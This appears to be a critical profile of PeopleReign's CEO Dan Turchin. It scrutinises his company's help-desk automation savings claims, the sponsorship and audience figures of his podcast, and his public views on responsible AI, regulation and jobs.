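The 65 percent figure stayed the same for five years while the company replaced much of its technology and gained customers. This is odd, because an average of real results would normally drift. The figure's meaning has also changed. In 2020 it was one officer's result, and in August 2021 it was one bank's. A month later, on Software Engineering Daily, Turchin said that about 65 percent of incoming issues were "good candidates" for automation, meaning that the software might handle them. By March 2022 it was what customers in general achieved.

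The 90 percent figure has a clearer origin, because in the same interview Turchin was comparing PeopleReign with the industry rate for an outside help desk. That rate may also be the basis for Astound's $25 figure. The rate is reasonable, since Krishnan cites research by the consultancy Deloitte that puts the average at $20 to $30 per request.

The two percentages are also easy to confuse when they appear together, because one applies to the number of requests and the other to the cost of each. A hypothetical company with 100,000 requests a year at $25 each spends $2.5 million. If 65 percent of the requests disappear and the rest still cost $25 each, it spends $875,000. If all 100,000 remain but cost 90 percent less, it spends $250,000. If both happen, it spends $2.50 on each of 35,000 requests, or $87,500 in total, a saving of 96.5 percent.

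The last result is hard to believe because the low cost, like Astound's $1.50, can apply only to requests that the software resolves by itself. On that reading, the virtual agent handles 65,000 requests at $2.50 each and live agents handle 35,000 at $25 each, so the company spends $1,037,500 and saves 58.5 percent before paying for PeopleReign. That would still be an excellent result, but the remaining bill is almost twelve times the figure a buyer would get by applying both percentages.

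As with Astound's figures, a buyer would need to know the customers, the period and the earlier costs behind these percentages. The definition of a solved request matters just as much. If an employee gives up on the virtual agent and asks a colleague instead of phoning the help desk, a careless count would include that as a success. Turchin said PeopleReign should get credit only when the employee confirms the problem is fixed. That is the right standard, but the company has not shown that its published figures meet it. The cost per ticket should also include the subscription, the installation and the time spent maintaining the system.

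PeopleReign's most detailed case study, *Better IT service through AI*, gives lower numbers. It describes an unnamed reinsurer with 14,500 employees in 25 countries, possibly the Zurich insurer that had used Watson. Calls fell by 45 percent and the average time to resolve a problem fell by 25 percent. The study's 90 percent figure is the fall in the number of dissatisfied employees. The reinsurer was using Classify and Recommend but had not yet deployed PeopleReign's virtual agent for chat and email, so the study can't show how well that product works. It also isn't obvious why sorting tickets better would stop so many people from calling, though better help articles may explain part of the drop.

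Research at the company had been taking more than an hour per ticket. Faster sorting and research saved the IT department about 20 hours a week.

PeopleReign's claim about how much time it saves employees has grown faster than any of these. In March 2022 Turchin said employees would get back an hour a week. Since December 2024 the company has promised to save every employee four to six hours a week, or 10 to 15 percent of a 40-hour week. Few people spend that long dealing with the help desk, so the saving would have to come from somewhere else, and the company has not explained where.

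Independent evidence is scarce. Krishnan's case comes from a university, but it was written with Turchin's collaboration, PeopleReign approved the text, and it carries a notice that it should not be used as primary data. On the software review site G2, a user at a real estate company praised PeopleReign in February 2026 for its quick installation and for carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. G2 labels the review as invited by the seller and incentivised, meaning the reviewer was offered something for writing it. The reviewer may have been sincere, but a company is more likely to invite its happy customers. Reviews on G2 also include a complaint about the work of integrating the software with other systems, which the Summer 2026 release was meant to make easier.

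## The podcast, columns, speaking and views on AI, 2019 to 2026

### From Astound's show to PeopleReign's

Turchin started "AI and the Future of Work" in 2019, while he was chief product officer of Astound, and the early show also advertised the company. In an old description still on the directory Hubhopper, Turchin sent listeners to Astound's website. The clearest example is the episode *The Future of ITSM with Brent Knipfer*, whose guest was a software architect at McDonald's, one of Astound's two named customers. The episode notes listed Astound's AI features and "what value do they bring" as topics, but didn't disclose that McDonald's was a customer.

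Turchin kept the show when he left Astound, and its description now promotes PeopleReign. Buzzsprout, which hosts the podcast, shows the current description above every episode, so the page for Knipfer's interview advertises both companies.

In August 2022 Ben Brennan, an author and former guest who runs a company called QSTAC, interviewed Turchin for PeopleReign's *Turn the tables!* (2022). They discussed how the podcast began, how investors should pick founders, and how AI could give "the next billion employees back an hour a day". Five months earlier, PeopleReign had promised an hour a week. Turchin gave his own account of the podcast's origin in a January 2026 post for PeopleReign (2026) marking the 365th episode. He wrote that he started the show to "catalyze the important discussion about how AI is impacting the human condition", and founded PeopleReign around the same time for the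 same reason. He may well have meant it, but he does not mention Astound in the account.

### Format and guests

Turchin releases a regular episode each week, an interview with one guest that usually runs 35 to 50 minutes. He often opens with listener messages and an "AI fun fact", a short discussion of a news story or study. He has asked several recent guests to predict what the world will be like in 2036 or to give advice to their younger selves. He also releases specials between the regular interviews, some of which splice together old conversations on one theme, such as AI and the law.

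Ten of the twelve guests on episodes 402 to 413 of Turchin's podcast were executives at companies that sell software or services to employers, including Slack, Snowflake and 1Password, according to his show page. The other two were Nick Mehta, a former software chief executive, and Steven Kotler, who writes about human performance. Guests over the whole run have been more varied, and include the neuroscientist David Eagleman, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Keith Sonderling, then a commissioner at the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

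In December 2024 the show's newsletter, AI&TFOW, announced a special episode with John Chambers, an investor in PeopleReign. The title disclosed the connection, describing the episode as about the future of work "and His Investment in PeopleReign".

Turchin also trades guest appearances with other podcast hosts, including Seth Earley and Alex Tsakiris. Independent reviews of his show are harder to find. The software executive Dave Kellogg wrote that Turchin had "been doing AI since long before it was cool" and that the show was always worth hearing, but this was in a Kellblog post announcing his own appearance, *My Fourth Appearance on AI and The Future of Work*.

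### How many episodes and how many listeners

The show reached episode 413 in November 2026, but directories list fewer episodes. In October, Turchin's Buzzsprout listing showed 382, although the newest was number 409. The total should be higher than 409 because the specials are numbered separately, and they had reached 31. That makes 440, and some unnumbered interviews would bring the figure close to the "450+" in the show's description, so the listing is about 60 to 70 episodes short.

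The missing episodes are probably old ones. In late January 2026 Turchin's listing showed 325 episodes when the newest was number 373 and there had been 19 specials, a shortfall of 67, about the same as in October. Turchin may have taken down some early recordings, including ones that promoted Astound. He may also have skipped some numbers when he stopped counting by season, since he still refers to one early interview as season 2, episode 47. The numbering is also inconsistent, as Mehta's interview is number 405 but its opening chapter heading gives the number as 404.

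Sources differ on whether the podcast's audience figure counts downloads or listeners. Turchin's biography at The Org lists "1 million downloads", while Constellation Research and his biography at Bytes and Banter list more than "1M listeners".

| Date | Source | Episodes | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | The Org | Over 250 | 1 million downloads |
| September 2024 | Bytes and Banter | Over 300 | More than a million listeners |
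| January 2026 | PeopleReign | 365 | More than a million listeners |
| October 2026 | Turchin, Buzzsprout listing | 450+ | 10 million+ downloads |

A download is one copy of one episode, so someone who follows a weekly show for a year can account for 50 downloads. Phone apps also download episodes that nobody plays. A million downloads over 250 episodes is an average of 4,000 per episode, which is a respectable audience for a podcast about business software but far fewer than a million people. Most likely, someone updating a biography changed "downloads" to "listeners" and later biographies copied the change.

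The newest figure, ten million downloads, would make a million listeners possible, since each would need to have downloaded only ten episodes in seven years. But to grow from one million downloads to ten million in about 200 episodes, the show would have needed some 45,000 downloads for each new episode, eleven times the earlier average, unless old episodes also found a large new audience. In December 2025 Turchin's Apple Podcasts page had a rating of 4.9 out of 5 from 34 people, which is weak evidence either way because few listeners rate podcasts. Download statistics from Buzzsprout would show whether the ten million figure is correct.

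### How the show is paid for

Turchin does not appear to have published what the show costs or earns. PeopleReign provides a website and its chief executive as host, and gets advertising in return. In August 2026, for instance, Turchin used the episode notes to invite listeners to a PeopleReign event on 17 September, where attendees would each receive a report, supposedly worth $499, on their company's use of AI.

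In autumn 2026 Turchin also included links in the notes for Freshworks (episodes 408 to 410), the file-storage company Box (411), the training company Guild (412) and Google Workspace (413). They look like advertisements, though none has a label such as "sponsored". The Freshworks address ends in "dant", apparently for Dan Turchin, which would let Freshworks count visitors from the show. The Google link leads to a report on AI adoption that Turchin contributed to, so that promotion may be part of a wider arrangement.

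The notes for episode 410, an interview with Freshworks's chief people officer, Johanna Jackman, ended with a link for listeners to see why the research firm Gartner had named Freshworks a leader in IT service management. Freshworks sells help-desk software, so it is in the same business as Turchin, as a competitor or a possible partner. Listeners couldn't tell from the notes whether Freshworks had paid for the link, the interview, both or neither.

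### Columns

Turchin belongs to the Forbes Technology Council, whose members pay a fee and can publish articles on the Forbes website. An article there is therefore not a sign that Forbes's own editors sought him out. In May 2024 Turchin (2024) summarised one of them, on the responsible use of AI for employee service, in three principles:

1. Companies shouldn't rely on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These suit research and creative work, whereas employee service needs "prescriptive AI".
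2. Administrators should switch on each of a virtual agent's skills deliberately, so that it can't do anything they haven't approved.
3. Carrying out requests matters more than answering common questions.

The second principle is sound advice for any software with access to staff accounts. All three also describe PeopleReign's product as Turchin was selling it. The first fits awkwardly with the company's releases, because PeopleReign had launched SupportGPT five months before the article and added support for other companies' models four months after it. Perhaps Turchin meant only that companies shouldn't use such models without connections and controls around them.

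His other columns are harder to trace. Goldin announced that Turchin had joined APMdigest's Vendor Forum as BigPanda's vice president of product, so the notice dates from 2015 or later. APMdigest publishes material from technology vendors in the forum and reserves its main blog for independent experts such as analysts and consultants. It isn't clear whether the vendors pay. The trade site ITChronicles has a biography of Turchin, but he may never have written a column for it.

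### Talks and guest appearances

Turchin's best-documented talk is his October 2025 keynote at TECHsurf, a conference for IT leaders in San Diego. His company, PeopleReign, wrote up the talk in *When your colleague's a bot*. In an undated notice, the civic group Leadership Greater Washington named him as the speaker for an event on AI in the workplace. His other recorded appearances are mostly on podcasts, including Skeptiko, Product Talk and Aithos.

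He has attended larger conferences as an interviewer. In 2026 he recorded episodes at HumanX, at Ai4 and Workday Rising in Las Vegas, and at AGI-26, a research meeting on artificial general intelligence. The show notes present him as the podcast's host, not as a conference speaker. At Workday Rising, two of his three guests were Workday executives, who discussed the products the company had just announced.

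Turchin repeats his favourite lines, and they have become bolder over time. According to a chapter heading in Earley AI Podcast's *Dan Turchin on AI and the Future of Work*, from about 2022, work will change more in the next 30 years than in the previous 300. By May 2024, Turchin had shortened the timeframe for that prediction from 30 years to three.

### What AI should do and who answers for it

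Turchin's basic rule, which he gave in a San Diego talk, is that "what can be predicted is better left to machines", while anything that "requires judgment or empathy" should stay with people. In the same talk he described AI as moving through four phases, from forecasting to conversation to the current "agentic" phase, in which software acts by itself. In the fourth, which he calls "metacognition", machines would exist physically alongside people and repair themselves. His examples run from sending tickets to the right team, which Astound's software did, to onboarding new employees without help and eventually to networks that fix their own faults.

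The rule is easier to apply to a password reset than to a question about mental health, which calls for empathy even though software can often answer it with standard advice. In his 2021 interview on Software Engineering Daily, Turchin was willing to let software answer such questions, but with a higher minimum confidence score. In practice, then, he would let software do some of the work the rule assigns to people when he trusted the answer.

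He also objects to treating AI as a person. In an interview on Aithos, described in PeopleReign's *Beyond the hype*, he complained that companies give their AI systems names, birthdays and photos, and proposed thinking of AI as "a proxy for math and statistics at scale". He thinks these human touches make employees fear for their jobs. The point is reasonable, though it seems at odds with a keynote subtitled "when your colleague's a bot".

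Turchin told Aithos that "AI is perfectly designed to replicate human bias" because it learns from whatever people have put on the internet. He recommends spending at least an hour on responsible use for every hour spent on design. That time would go into tracing where data came from, looking for hidden bias, building automatic accuracy checks, making decisions explainable and planning for surprises. These steps are sensible, and bias matters in his own market. For example, a program trained on old tickets could learn to give some offices slower service because they had always received it.

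Turchin told Aithos that when AI makes a wrong decision, the one responsible is "always the human", since people write the algorithms, produce the data and choose when to use the result. This principle gives little help in deciding which human is responsible. If a virtual agent tells an employee that she has ten days of leave when she has five, the fault might lie with the seller, the administrator who set the minimum confidence score, or whoever wrote the leave policy. A contract between PeopleReign and a customer would have to divide up that responsibility.

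Turchin wants AI vendors and employees to be open about AI. In Products That Count's *PeopleReign CEO on humanizing work through responsible AI*, he contrasted PeopleReign's "open box" with "black box" models and called for explanations of what data a system uses, how it reaches decisions and how people can intervene. In San Diego he asked the audience to pledge to share "openly and enthusiastically" when and how AI had helped with their work. He also said that nobody should be penalised for using modern tools. PeopleReign offers coaching, training and certification to go with the pledge.

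Asked about the electricity and water that data centres use, Turchin told Aithos that he didn't expect people to be using large language models in five years, "maybe not even three years", because more efficient designs would replace them. If he is right, PeopleReign will have to rebuild part of its product again. The interview is undated, but his podcast had nearly 400 episodes at the time, so it probably took place between late 2025 and the summer of 2026.

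### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Turchin has said little in these talks and interviews about what governments should require. The responsible practices he describes are for companies to adopt themselves, and in San Diego he mentioned regulatory enforcement as a source of new jobs. He recommended *Techlash* by Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, and *More than a Glitch*, Meredith Broussard's book about bias in technology, but that doesn't necessarily mean he endorses their proposals.

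He has said even less about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. In San Diego he listed ethical concerns in the order he expected them to matter. He put intellectual property and accountability for algorithms first, then geopolitics and explainability, and last the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. He doesn't avoid the subject, since in August 2026 he released a long interview with Goertzel about who should control artificial general intelligence, but the warnings in that episode's notes are Goertzel's.

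### Jobs

Turchin has been consistently optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. He wrote in 2024 that AI is "not here to take jobs", and PeopleReign introduced his Skeptiko interview with the claim that "AI is creating jobs". His main argument, as he told Aithos, is that the printing press, the steam engine, the car, the computer and the internet all disrupted work, and each time people created new industries with jobs that were "better for humans, higher paying, safer". He argues that if AI takes over "dull, dirty, and dangerous" tasks, people will be free to do work that nobody has thought of yet.

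In San Diego he tried to quantify this, using self-driving vehicles as an example. According to PeopleReign's account, these vehicles account for 0.01 percent of commutes today, and 8.1 million people work in human transport. Turchin projected that the vehicles' share of commutes would grow by 1,500 percent by 2035 and that 103 million new jobs would come with it, in fields such as urban planning, data analysis and ethics oversight.

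The figures are implausible. An increase of 1,500 percent is a sixteenfold rise, which would take self-driving vehicles from 0.01 to 0.16 percent of commutes, or about one in 625. It is very hard to see how that could create 103 million jobs, almost thirteen for every person who now works in transport. And if people still drove more than 99 percent of commutes, the example would be almost no evidence of what happens to drivers when machines replace them. PeopleReign may have garbled a slide, but it published the numbers without a source.

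The historical argument is stronger, but it is about whole economies over decades. New jobs can appear in one place while a particular group of workers loses out in another, and the people who lose the old jobs may not get the new ones.

Whether AI is already putting people out of work is disputed. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs*, from late 2025, set out the main positions. US layoffs in October 2025 were the highest for that month in more than two decades, and companies blamed AI for some of them. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings argued that AI was disrupting the labour market no more than the internet or personal computers had, and that recent graduates' difficulties came from problems in particular industries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

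Turchin's own business bears on the question, because answering help-desk calls is a common first job in IT. If PeopleReign's software cuts tickets as much as the company promises, a customer can move the spare staff to more interesting work, as Turchin hopes, or employ fewer people. He knows that some companies cut staff, because he told the story of Bruce Murray's company, which reduced its help-desk staff before its new portal had proved itself. PeopleReign's case studies would be more useful evidence on jobs if they included what happened to the live agents.

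Turchin has covered AI's effect on jobs on his show. In summer 2026, an "AI fun fact" under the heading "Beyond Job Replacement, How AI Can Improve Work" drew on Anthropic's research into AI and the labour market. He talked with Mehta about the poor job market for new graduates in business and computer science, and with Cesar Carvalho, who runs the employee wellness company Wellhub, about layoffs that companies justify by pointing to AI. Carvalho argued that employers should use AI to pay for retraining instead. The notes for the show's International Youth Day special, in August 2026, were more cheerful. They said that AI "is not a threat" to people starting their careers, who had an "unfair advantage" because they had no outdated habits to unlearn.
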